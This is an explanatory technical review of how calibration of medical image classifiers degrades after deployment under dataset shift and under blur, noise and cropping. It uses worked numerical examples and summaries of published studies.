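# Detecting calibration degradation in medical image classifiers without labelled data

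## What is calibration, and why is it hard to check after deployment?

A medical image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image such as a chest radiograph, mammogram or retinal photograph and returns a probability for each finding on its list. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the findings are present. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) gives the standard example: for a calibrated classifier, 80% of the images scored 0.8 for the positive class belong to that class.

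Developers check calibration before release, on images for which they have diagnoses. After release, a hospital has plenty of images but few confirmed diagnoses. It also buys new scanners, changes its protocols and sees different patients, all of which can degrade calibration. The problem is to detect, from the images and the classifier's outputs alone, when cases given a probability of 0.8 no longer turn out to be positive about 80% of the time.

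### One radiograph, from pixels to a decision

Take the radiograph of a patient with sudden chest pain, and a classifier for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Many layers of arithmetic turn the pixels into a single raw score $z$, the logit, which can be any number at all. A sigmoid function then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of −1.0 gives a probability of 0.27. Suppose the hospital puts any radiograph at 0.20 or above at the top of the radiologist's worklist, while the rest wait their turn. This radiograph goes to the top. Setting the threshold at 0.20 implies that reading a pneumothorax late is four times as bad as interrupting the radiologist needlessly, but only if 20% of radiographs given a probability of 0.20 actually show a pneumothorax.

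Now the hospital installs new image-processing software, and every logit drops by 1. The patient with chest pain is B in this (invented) table.

| Patient | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.60 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.27 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| C | −2.5 | 0.08 | −3.5 | 0.03 |

A still ranks above B, and B above C, so a measure based only on ranking would not change. But B now falls below 0.20, so B waits.

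Clinical models do drift in this way. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, recount a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which the ranking of patients held steady while the predicted risks moved away from the real ones. (Those models predict from patient data rather than images, so this is an analogy.)

A classifier can also be miscalibrated from the first day of use. Developers often train a network on equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases, by synthesising rare ones or dropping common ones, although few patients in the clinic have the disease. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the best-known synthesis technique, reports that this makes the probabilities for the rare class too high and does not improve the ranking of cases. Moving the decision threshold has the same effect on classification decisions as resampling but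 does not change the probabilities. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review reported a calibration measure. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents a tool for plotting predicted against observed frequencies, shows the same overconfidence in rare classes after resampling.

### Accuracy, ranking, confidence and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of images on which the predicted class is right. With $n$ images, predicted classes $\hat y_i$ and true classes $y_i$,

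$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$$

Discrimination is how well the scores rank diseased cases above healthy ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the software change above does not change it.

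Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts. For a yes-or-no finding that is $c = \max(p, 1-p)$. Patient B, at a disease probability of 0.27, has the predicted class "no pneumothorax" with confidence 0.73. The hospital's threshold of 0.20 governs the action and has no bearing on this number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of correct predictions equals that confidence:

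$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for all } c$$

The simplest summary of a classifier's miscalibration is the confidence gap, which is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. A positive gap means the classifier is overconfident.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated without its confidences being useful. If it gave every image a confidence of 0.80 and got 80% of them right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from its outputs which 20% were wrong. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, treat confident errors as a separate problem for this reason.

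The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the mean squared difference between the disease probability and the outcome (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Write $\eta(p)$ for the share of diseased patients among those with score $p$. In expectation the Brier score then splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(p-\eta(p))^2\big] + E\big[\eta(p)(1-\eta(p))\big]$$

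The first part of the Brier score is zero for a calibrated classifier, and the second shrinks as the scores separate diseased from healthy patients. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared calibration methods on real shifts in medical and other images. They point out that the Brier score needs no bins and uses the probabilities of all classes. But *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, describes it as an overall performance measure, so a worse Brier score may come from worse calibration, worse ranking or both.

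The Brier score also looks flattering when disease is rare. In *MIRROR*, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) trained a student prototype on chest radiographs of 64 by 64 pixels and tested it on 12,000 images for 14 findings. Its Brier score was 0.045, only slightly better than the 0.047 a program would get by ignoring the image and always returning the prevalence $\pi$ of each finding. That baseline is the average of $\pi(1-\pi)$ over the 14 findings. For 11 of the findings the prototype never reached a probability of 0.5 on any image, although its ranking beat chance on all of them. They attribute this to the threshold and the calibration together, but the threshold alone may explain it. An enlarged heart appeared in 2.7% of the test images, and a weak but perfectly calibrated classifier would hardly ever go above 0.5 for a finding that rare.

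### Expected calibration error, with an example

The confidence gap has an obvious weakness, which is that overconfidence on some images can offset underconfidence on others. The expected calibration error (ECE) deals with this by sorting the images into $M$ bins by confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy inside each bin. If bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ images with average confidence $\text{conf}(B_m)$ and accuracy $\text{acc}(B_m)$,

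$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Take 100 images in three bins.

| Images | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.020 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.88 | +0.07 | 0.035 |

The ECE is 0.055. Mean confidence is 0.835 and overall accuracy is 0.82, so the confidence gap is only 0.015. The classifier is underconfident on hard images and overconfident on easy ones, and these errors mostly cancel in the confidence gap.

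The ECE can never be smaller than the absolute gap. Both add up the same differences with the same weights, but the ECE drops the minus signs before adding, while the gap adds first:

$$\Big|\sum_m w_m\,(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_m w_m\,\big|\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m\big|, \qquad w_m = \frac{|B_m|}{n}$$

The gap between average confidence and accuracy equals the ECE when no bins err in opposite directions, and is smaller otherwise. A large gap therefore implies a large ECE, but a small gap doesn't rule one out. A monitoring method that estimates accuracy without labels yields only this gap, so on its own it gives just a lower limit for the ECE.

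### Why a measured ECE needs suspicion

Sampling error alone could produce an ECE close to the one measured in this example. Suppose the classifier were perfectly calibrated, with true accuracies of exactly 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 in the three bins. In a sample of 20 images at 0.60, the observed accuracy would still, by chance, differ from 0.60 by an average of 0.086. The ECE uses the absolute values of these differences, so positive and negative ones do not cancel. Across all three bins, the expected ECE is about 0.047, only slightly below the measured 0.055.

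In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier with realistic confidences. They drew a million samples of 200 cases each and computed the ECE of each sample with the usual 15 equal-width bins. The values were systematically well above zero, although the true calibration error was zero.

For classifiers that really are miscalibrated, however, Roelofs and colleagues found that ECE can be biased in either direction, because binning introduces its own error. A wide bin averages over cases with opposite errors, which offset each other. If all 100 images in the example go into one bin, the ECE falls to 0.015, the difference between average confidence and accuracy. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports such underestimates in practice, since most of an image network's confidences tend to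 fall into one or two of the 15 bins.

Using more bins fixes that but makes the estimate noisy again. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a bound on the total bias that is lowest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size. Even then, the bound shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many labelled images. Roelofs and colleagues recommend putting equal numbers of cases in each bin, and either subtracting an estimate of the bias or using the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises with confidence. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a classifier to the scores instead of using bins. Comparing ECE values from two papers, or from two months at one hospital, means little unless the bins and sample sizes are similar.

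### The predicted class and the disease are different questions

The ECE formula above covers only the predicted class, but a clinician usually wants to know how likely the disease is. When the disease is rare, a model can look perfectly calibrated for the predicted class while its disease probabilities are badly off. The following example uses 10,000 invented patients, 2.8% of whom have the disease.

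| Disease probability given | Patients | Diseased | Observed frequency | Confidence | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 1,800 | 100 | 0.056 | 0.90 | 1,700 |
| 0.01 | 8,000 | 80 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 7,920 |

Grouped by confidence, 2,000 of these patients are at 0.90, with 1,800 correct predictions (90%), and 8,000 are at 0.99, with 99% correct. Accuracy equals confidence in both groups, so the ECE is exactly zero. Yet half of the patients who receive a disease probability of 0.90 are healthy. These errors don't show up in the ECE because the many easy healthy cases at the same confidence raise the group's accuracy to 90%.

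The same kind of error computed on the disease probability is only 0.016, because the 200 alarming cases make up 2% of the total, so the high scores have to be checked separately. *Metrics reloaded* points out that calibration of the predicted class, of each class taken alone and of the whole set of probabilities are different conditions, and that a system can meet some and fail others.

A fair check of calibration groups patients by the score they received and then counts how many in each group have the disease. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) reports an error for the positive class that instead groups patients by their true condition. For an intensive care model that combined chest radiographs with patient records, this error was 49.20%, while the average ECE over 25 conditions was 2.08%. A perfectly calibrated model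 would also do badly on the positive-class measure. If a model gives a score of 0.10 to a hundred patients and ten of them have the disease, it is exactly right, but those ten taken by themselves have a disease frequency of 1 and a score of 0.10. The 49.20% figure therefore shows mostly that diseased patients often get low scores, which is a failure of discrimination.

Errors can cancel even among patients with the same predicted probability of disease. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes how a classifier's predictions can be too high in one region of the inputs and too low in another, while a plot of predicted against observed frequency shows no miscalibration. Such a classifier remains calibrated only while the mix of patients stays the same.

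### Temperature scaling

The most common repair for miscalibration, which also appears in most of the research on monitoring, is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by a single number $T$, the temperature, before the logits are converted into probabilities. A $T$ above 1 pulls probabilities towards the middle, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them to the extremes. Developers choose the $T$ that makes the known outcomes in a labelled validation set most likely. Dividing by a positive number keeps the largest logit the largest, so the predicted classes don't change. Guo and colleagues found this surprisingly effective, with the ECE of one network on a standard set of everyday photographs falling from 16.53% to 1.26%. In a hospital, however, temperature scaling can still change decisions that use a different threshold from the one that sets the predicted class: with $T = 2$, patient C in the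 first table goes from 0.08 to 0.22, above the worklist threshold of 0.20. It also cannot undo the software change that lowered all the logits by 1, because it only stretches or shrinks them around zero. Correcting that shift would also require adding a constant, as the older method of Platt scaling does. Guo and colleagues assume throughout that validation and test images come from the same distribution, and a hospital cannot count on this after deployment.

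### What can change

The labelled development images are the source data, and the unlabelled images collected after deployment are the target data. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ the disease and $Z$ the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly. Researchers classify the differences between source and target by which probabilities change and which stay the same.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Clinical example |
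|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$, the mix of images | $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance of disease given an image | A classifier from elderly patients goes into use with younger ones |
| Prevalence shift (label shift) | $P(Y)$, the share of diseased patients | $P(X \mid Y)$, how diseased and healthy images look | An outbreak of pneumonia |
| Acquisition shift | $P(X \mid Z)$, how anatomy becomes an image | The patients and their diseases | A new scanner or protocol |
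| Change in the disease-image relation (concept shift) | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Possibly $P(X)$ | A new guideline redraws the line between normal and diseased |

The definition of acquisition shift comes from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019), which uses the hidden anatomy to distinguish changes in the patients from changes in the machine. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) likewise describes acquisition shift as a change in the function that maps the hidden state to the image.

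Covariate shift can make a classifier miscalibrated even though the chance of disease given an image stays the same. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.30 both to patients who can stand for their radiograph, 20% of whom have the disease, and to patients imaged in bed, 40% of whom have it. With equal numbers of each, 30% have the disease and the score is correct. If a new ward sends more bedridden patients and they come to make up 80% of those who score 0.30, the frequency of disease rises to 36% and the score is too low.

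Prevalence shift necessarily makes a calibrated classifier miscalibrated. If a disease becomes more common but diseased images look the same as before, Bayes' rule makes disease more likely for any given image, so the classifier's old probabilities are too low. Guan and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, used in one where 20% do.

Acquisition shift is harder to classify. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) and other reviews list new scanners under covariate shift. This is correct as long as a given pattern of pixels implies the same chance of disease on both the old and new scanners. But if the new scanner's sharpening filter makes ordinary blood vessels look like the fine lines of a scarred lung, the same pattern implies a lower chance of disease than before, so $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed too.

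The relation between disease and image can also change because the disease itself looks different, as with a new variant of a lesion. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this manifestation shift and says that correcting for it requires strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed.

Hospitals experience several kinds of dataset shift at once, and these are hard to tell apart from the model's outputs. If the average predicted probability of disease rises from one month to the next, the cause may be more sick patients or a new scanner. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) starts from this ambiguity, which matters in practice because the usual correction for a prevalence shift assumes that nothing else has shifted.

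### Why the diagnoses are missing

With enough confirmed diagnoses none of this would need clever methods. The hospital would compute the ECE every month and be done.

Some diagnoses can only be confirmed long after the image is taken. In breast screening, a mammogram counts as healthy only if no cancer appears afterwards, and *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* used follow-up periods of 12, 24, 36 and 48 months. A hospital that waited for such labels would learn about a faulty software update a year or more after it happened.

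Some labels exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test. A patient with a suspicious reading gets a biopsy, while one with a clear radiograph goes home. If doctors chose whom to test only by the classifier's score, the observed disease frequencies at the tested scores would still be right, and only the low scores would go unchecked. But doctors also consider symptoms and history, so among patients with the same score they test the ones who seem sicker. The tested group therefore contains more disease than the untested one, and a check on that group makes the classifier's probabilities look too low even if they are accurate. The selection gets worse if doctors see the classifier's output before deciding whom to test.

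Many images never receive an independent diagnosis. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that finds inflammation at the roots of teeth, found that in 33 of 44 studies the reference diagnosis was an expert's reading of the same image the software had received. Only eight studies had a reference independent of that image. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a thesis on calibration and noisy labels, notes that physicians may also disagree about the diagnosis of the same medical image. Even perfect agreement with such labels therefore shows only that a classifier matches a reader who may be wrong.

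Hospitals mostly rely on that kind of reference. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, ten participants were not monitoring their AI at all, largely because many of their projects were still in early validation. A fairly common way to evaluate the software was to compare its results with the radiologists' reports by hand. This catches obvious disagreements, but estimating a calibration curve precisely takes a great many comparisons, and a report is not an independent reference if the radiologist saw the software's answer first. Even large centres are at an early stage. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mayo Clinic's 17 in-house radiology algorithms and notes that few reports of practical monitoring experience exist.

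Of the two quantities in the confidence gap, mean confidence and accuracy, a hospital can measure only the first every day without labelling images. In the worked example, it could calculate the mean confidence of 0.835 from the classifier's outputs alone, but it would have to infer the accuracy of 0.82.

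## What do blur, noise and cropping do to a classifier's confidence?

When blur, noise or cropping makes a classifier less accurate, its confidence can fall, stay the same or rise. Calibration does not suffer if confidence falls as fast as accuracy. The change in confidence depends on what the corruption removes from the image and how the network combines what is left.

Most image networks have two parts. An encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, each of which responds to some pattern such as an edge or a texture. A final layer multiplies every feature $f_j$ by a fixed weight $w_j$ and adds the products to a constant $b$, which gives the logit:

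$$z = b + \sum_j w_j f_j$$

A corruption that changes each feature $j$ by $\delta_j$ changes the logit by $\sum_j w_j\delta_j$. This sum has no term for image quality, so the classifier's confidence in a yes-or-no finding falls only if the change brings the logit closer to zero.

A pneumothorax shows up on a radiograph as a thin line where the edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall. Suppose a classifier gives a logit of −3.5 when there is no line, and a sharp line adds 4.0. In the invented example below, the patient has a pneumothorax and the image gets steadily worse.

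| Share of the line's signal left | Logit | Disease probability | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.62 | Pneumothorax | 0.62 |
| 75% | −0.5 | 0.38 | No pneumothorax | 0.62 |
| 50% | −1.5 | 0.18 | No pneumothorax | 0.82 |
| 0% | −3.5 | 0.03 | No pneumothorax | 0.97 |

Someone who watched only the confidence would see it climb from 0.62 to 0.97 and might well conclude that the images were improving.

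### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so fine detail goes first. Gaussian blur weights the neighbours by a bell curve of width $s$. It multiplies the contrast of stripes spaced $\lambda$ pixels apart by

$$e^{-2\pi^2 s^2/\lambda^2}$$

When $s$ is 2 pixels, stripes 4 pixels apart keep less than 1% of their contrast, stripes 8 pixels apart keep 29%, and stripes 40 pixels apart keep 95%. Blur can therefore erase the edge of a collapsed lung from a radiograph while the outline of the heart looks almost unchanged.

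If a sharp radiograph shows no pleural line, that is good evidence that the patient has no pneumothorax. Blur can hide the line, so its absence from a blurred radiograph is almost no evidence, but the classifier computes similar features from both images and gives them similar scores. Suppose 10% of a group of patients have a pneumothorax and blur hides every line. The classifier above gives each patient a 0.03 probability of pneumothorax, so its confidence is 0.97 but its accuracy is 0.90. A calibrated classifier would have given each patient a probability of 0.10.

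Blur affects large findings less than small ones. It barely changes the features that respond to an enlarged heart, for example, so confidence and accuracy should both stay roughly where they were. Blur could also cause false alarms, because a blurred lung looks hazy and haze is a sign of pneumonia.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks lose confidence as images get worse. It applied nine corruptions to microscope images of lymph nodes and cervical cells. Two were blurs: defocus, which imitates a scanner whose autofocus misses, and motion blur, which imitates a sample that moves during the exposure. Each image had a clean version and five of increasing severity, giving 15 pairs. In each pair, the worse version ought to get the lower confidence. Averaged over all nine corruptions, the network was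 more confident in the worse version in 36% to 54% of pairs, depending on the network and the dataset. A random order would give 50%.

The measure counts a rise in confidence from 0.998 to 0.999 the same as a rise from 0.6 to 0.9, so some of the disorder may be trivial. But corruption more than doubled the error rate of ResNet-50, a widely used network, from 12.5% on clean lymph node images to 28.8% on corrupted ones.

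Zhang and colleagues showed experts 135 corrupted images from each of two datasets, and the experts still recognised 118 and 127 of them correctly. The check was small, since each set of 135 was made from only three originals. But it suggests that the networks often failed on images a pathologist could still use, and so that the errors came largely from how the networks' features responded to the corruption.

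### Noise

Noise adds a random amount to each pixel, so single pixels become unreliable, but averages over many pixels stay accurate. Suppose a nodule is 5 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20 levels. If the nodule covers 400 pixels, the noise in their average is $20/\sqrt{400} = 1$ level, and the nodule stands out. If it covers 16 pixels, the noise in the average is 5 levels, as large as the nodule's contrast. Noise therefore hides findings that are both small and faint. A thin but very bright line can stay visible in noise, though blur would erase it.

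One might expect the noise to average out inside the network as well. It often doesn't, because many networks set negative responses to zero before passing them to the next layer. If a pattern detector receives pure noise $n$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output is then

$$E[\max(0,n)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

Noise thus raises the average of many features on every image, diseased or healthy, and the final layer then shifts all the logits in one direction. If the shift is about equal for every image, it harms calibration without changing the ranking, as when new software lowered every logit by 1. The direction depends on the weights. If the network treats speckled texture as evidence of disease, noise raises the disease probabilities. Confidence then rises on images that already scored above 0.5. On images that scored below 0.5, it falls until the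 score reaches 0.5 and rises after that.

Realistic noise differs between types of imaging. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built *MedMNIST-C*, a benchmark of corrupted images from 12 medical datasets and nine kinds of imaging, and chose the corruptions separately for each dataset. Breast ultrasound images get speckle noise, which comes from the scattering of sound waves. Chest radiographs get four types of noise, including shot noise, the random variation in the number of X-ray photons that reach the detector. Microscope images of tissue get air bubbles and stain deposits instead of noise.

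How much noise lowers accuracy also depends on the network. Di Salvo and colleagues scored networks by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common classes don't dominate. Over all datasets, ResNet-50 fell from 75.4% on clean images to 56.2% on corrupted ones, while a vision transformer (a network that processes the image as a sequence of patches) fell only from 78.9% to 72.0%. The transformer's lead was largest under noise and digital faults such as compression. These scores don't take confidence into account, so a network could do well on *MedMNIST-C* and still be badly calibrated.

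When Di Salvo and colleagues included the same corruptions in a small network's training and test images, its AUROC on corrupted images rose by 9.2 points on average. The gain was 4.0 points when they tested it only on categories of corruption that they had left out of training. A developer who trains on noisy images therefore can't assume the same gain on blurred ones.

### Cropping

Cropping can remove the signs of disease while leaving the rest of the image clear. When a patient stands, the air of a pneumothorax usually collects at the top of the lung. If a badly positioned radiograph cuts off the top, what remains may be a sharp picture of healthy lung, and the classifier scores it as healthy.

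The next example applies such a fault to images of 1,000 hypothetical patients. The classifier is calibrated on full images, and it predicts a 0.90 probability of disease when it detects a line and 0.02 otherwise. Cropping then removes the line from the images of 30 diseased patients.

| | Patients at 0.90 | Diseased | Patients at 0.02 | Diseased | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
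| Full images | 100 | 90 | 900 | 18 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| Cropped images | 70 | 60 | 930 | 48 | 0.974 | 0.942 |

Accuracy falls by three percentage points, while mean confidence rises slightly. Among patients who score 0.02, more than 4% now have the disease, compared with the 2% expected if the classifier were well calibrated.

Cropping also removes context and changes scale. Radiologists judge the size of a heart by comparing it with the width of the chest. If a crop keeps 80% of the width and the software then enlarges the picture to the network's fixed input size, everything in it looks 1.25 times as large. A normal heart fills more of the frame, and the ribs needed to judge its relative size may be gone. The classifier's predicted probability of an enlarged heart could then rise on every image. A crop that removes only empty background may change only the scale.

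There is less experimental evidence on cropping than on blur or noise, and most of it is indirect. *MedMamba* (2024), which presents a network for medical images, reports that shifting fetal ultrasound images within the frame cut accuracy by 3.4%. Shifting resembles cropping because it pushes some anatomy out of the frame, but it doesn't change the scale. *MedMNIST-C* doesn't include cropping, but for skin images it includes camera lettering and the black corners left by a dermatoscope (a skin microscope), both of which cover part of the image. Pen marks also cover parts of pathology slides. On one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, most networks made errors on fewer than 20% of images with pen marks, compared with more than 30% of images with defocus blur.

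All of these figures concern accuracy. A calibration error for cropping alone is missing, with separate results for images that still contain the finding and images that don't. A crop that leaves the finding in the frame may be harmless, so averaging the two groups would hide the effect of cropping the finding out. Researchers could run this experiment on any dataset in which radiologists have outlined the findings.

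### What a severity level means

A severity level is a setting of the program that corrupts the image. The usual five levels come from ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted everyday photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. In *MedMNIST-C*, a brightness corruption might multiply the brightness by 1.1 at level 1 and by 1.9 at level 5. The settings differ between datasets. Level 3 blur and level 3 noise are also not matched in strength, so a finding that blur does more damage than noise may only reflect a stronger blur setting.

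*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) instead ties its severity levels to diagnosis. Three radiologists looked at each type of degradation over a continuous range of strengths and marked a mild level, where the diagnostic features are still intact, and a severe level, where diagnosis is difficult but possible. This makes different types of degradation more comparable, and means that a wrong answer at the severe level is one a good radiologist might have avoided.

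Synthetic corruptions only imitate real ones. Experts who reviewed Zhang and colleagues' corrupted images thought that 127 of the 135 in one set and 130 of the 135 in the other could occur in practice. A more demanding test used images of cervical cells from more than six hospitals that had supplied no training data. Across the trained networks, errors at these hospitals did not correlate with errors on clean validation images (−0.02), but correlated moderately with errors on corrupted images (0.45). This shows that synthetic corruptions help to pick the network that will make fewer errors elsewhere, but not that they predict how much its calibration will change.

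### Calibration on corrupted images

The early evidence on calibration came from outside medicine. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested a range of methods on artificial shifts. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023), in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, call it the first comprehensive evaluation of its kind and report that uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift got stronger, whatever the calibration method. They add that medical tasks, unlike the standard benchmarks, often have only two classes of very unequal size and few labelled images. These results may therefore not carry over to medical tasks.

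In *CRS-Bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for 15 ready-made encoders on skin, retinal and chest images. They kept each encoder fixed and trained only a final logistic regression layer on its features. They corrupted the test images with Gaussian blur, JPEG compression, reduced contrast, noise or a smaller field of view, at three severities each, and gave every encoder the same corrupted images. They computed the ECE with 15 equal-width bins.

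| Images | Size of dataset | AUROC on clean images | Rise in ECE under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (APTOS 2019), five grades of disease | 3,662 | 0.924 (LLaVA-Med) | 0.128 on average, 0.418 at worst (LLaVA-Med) |
| Skin (ISIC 2019), eight classes | 25,331 | 0.960 (MedGemma), 0.957 (MedSigLIP) | 0.113 (MedGemma), 0.094 (MedSigLIP) |
| Chest radiographs (CheXpert), 14 findings | 191,229 | 0.686 to 0.816 (all encoders) | 0.038 at most (any encoder) |

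For LLaVA-Med on retinal images, the worst condition raised the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 0.42. The retinal dataset is small, so its ECEs have more sampling error than the others, but not enough to explain a rise this large. On skin images, MedGemma and MedSigLIP still separated the classes well while their ECE rose by about 0.1. These results are more worrying for a hospital because checking only how well the models rank cases would have missed most of the problem.

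Across the 43 combinations of encoder and dataset that Lin and colleagues tested, the loss of discrimination, measured by the fall in AUROC, had a correlation of 0.63 with the loss of calibration. A linear relation between the two therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in calibration loss. The robustness score in *CRS-Bench* uses only AUROC, so an encoder can score well on it even if its probabilities become poorly calibrated.

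Chest radiographs may appear less affected by corruption because of rare findings and weak classifiers, rather than robust calibration. For CheXpert, the ECE is an average over 14 findings. Several are uncommon, and the encoders separate them only moderately well. A weak classifier for a rare finding gives nearly everyone a low probability, so corruption has little confidence to distort. The ECE can then stay small while the few high scores become unreliable, as in the earlier example of 10,000 patients. Calibration curves for each finding are needed to test this explanation.

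The noise in *CRS-Bench* is also an odd choice. Rician noise is the noise of MRI scanners, and the benchmark contains no MRI. It turns a pixel value $x$ into

$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{(x+n_r)^2 + n_i^2}$$

where $n_r$ and $n_i$ are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Where $x$ is zero, the result averages about $1.25\,\sigma$, while bright pixels hardly change on average. The black surround of a retinal photograph therefore turns grey, which no real camera noise would do in quite this way. That may have contributed to the large rises on retinal images. Lin and colleagues report the rise in ECE over all five perturbations together, so the share due to noise, blur or cropping remains unknown.

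These numbers are not a reliable forecast for a particular hospital's classifier, because developers often retrain the encoder as well as the final layer. When Lin and colleagues partly retrained the encoders, the top three on their combined score stayed on top, but the fourth fell to thirteenth.

Corrupting an image doesn't always increase calibration error. In a chest radiograph study with 30 conditions, ECE fell in 22 of 60 pairs of model and condition. This can happen if the classifier starts out underconfident. For example, if its confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.90, a corruption that lowers accuracy by ten percentage points without changing confidence brings the two into agreement at 0.80.

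### Models that answer questions about images

Some hospitals may use general models that take an image and a written question and reply in text. These don't necessarily offer a probability for each answer, so Liu and colleagues had to construct a confidence. They put the same multiple-choice question to a model ten times, with some randomness in its output, and measured how much the answers varied. If $p_i$ is the share of replies that chose option $i$ out of $K$ options, the confidence is

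$$C = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

Ten identical answers give a confidence $C$ of 1, and an even spread over all the options gives 0. The paper calls the mean of $C$ minus the accuracy the calibration shift, which is the confidence gap computed with a different measure of confidence.

One study tested 40 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 24,894 questions about images from seven kinds of imaging, with 18 types of degradation. The calibration shift was positive for every model at every quality level, and it grew from the clean images to the severely degraded ones. One model found a liver lesion in a clean CT scan but missed it, with similar confidence, in a degraded scan where it was still visible.

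The size of the gap is hard to interpret because $C$ is not a probability of being right. Suppose a question has four options, and eight of ten replies give one answer while two give another. Then $C$ is 0.64. If the majority answer is right on 80% of such questions, the share of votes is perfectly calibrated, but the formula makes the model look underconfident by 0.16. On questions like these the measure is biased against finding overconfidence, so a positive gap is stronger evidence of it. However, ten replies is a small sample. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time will still give it in all ten replies about 35% of the time, and so score a confidence of 1.

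Accuracy fell by 3.1 to 8.6 points between clean and severely degraded images, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues call this a collapse, which is too strong. GPT-5 went from 70.3% on clean images to 69.1% at the mild level and 64.3% at the severe level, and three models did slightly better on mildly degraded images than on clean ones. If a model's replies stayed as consistent as before, the gap between consistency and accuracy would widen by as much as accuracy fell. The gap can therefore widen without the model becoming more confident.

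### Comparing the corruptions

*MedQ-Deg* allows the fairest comparison between types of degradation, because radiologists set the levels. The losses attributed to Liu and colleagues in the table are averages over the 40 models and both levels.

| Corruption | Clinical fault | What goes first | Loss of accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur and low resolution | Poor focus, movement during exposure | Thin lines, small dots | 3.0 points (Liu and colleagues) | No separate ECE; on pathology slides, confidence often failed to fall with severity (Zhang and colleagues, all corruptions together) |
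| Noise | Low X-ray dose, detector electronics | Small, faint findings | 3.2 points (Liu and colleagues) | No separate ECE |
| Cropping | Bad positioning, narrow field of view | Anatomy at the edge, context | 3.4% for shifted fetal ultrasound (*MedMamba*) | No separate ECE; one of five perturbations in *CRS-Bench* |
| Rotation and shift | Patient in the wrong position | Usual orientation, anatomy at the edge | 4.6 points (Liu and colleagues) | No separate ECE |
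| Brightness and contrast | Wrong exposure | Differences between similar tissues | 2.0 points (Liu and colleagues) | No separate ECE; reduced contrast is one of five perturbations in *CRS-Bench* |
| Artefacts | Incomplete CT or MRI measurements, dirt on slides | Depends on the artefact | 5.4 points (Liu and colleagues) | No separate ECE |

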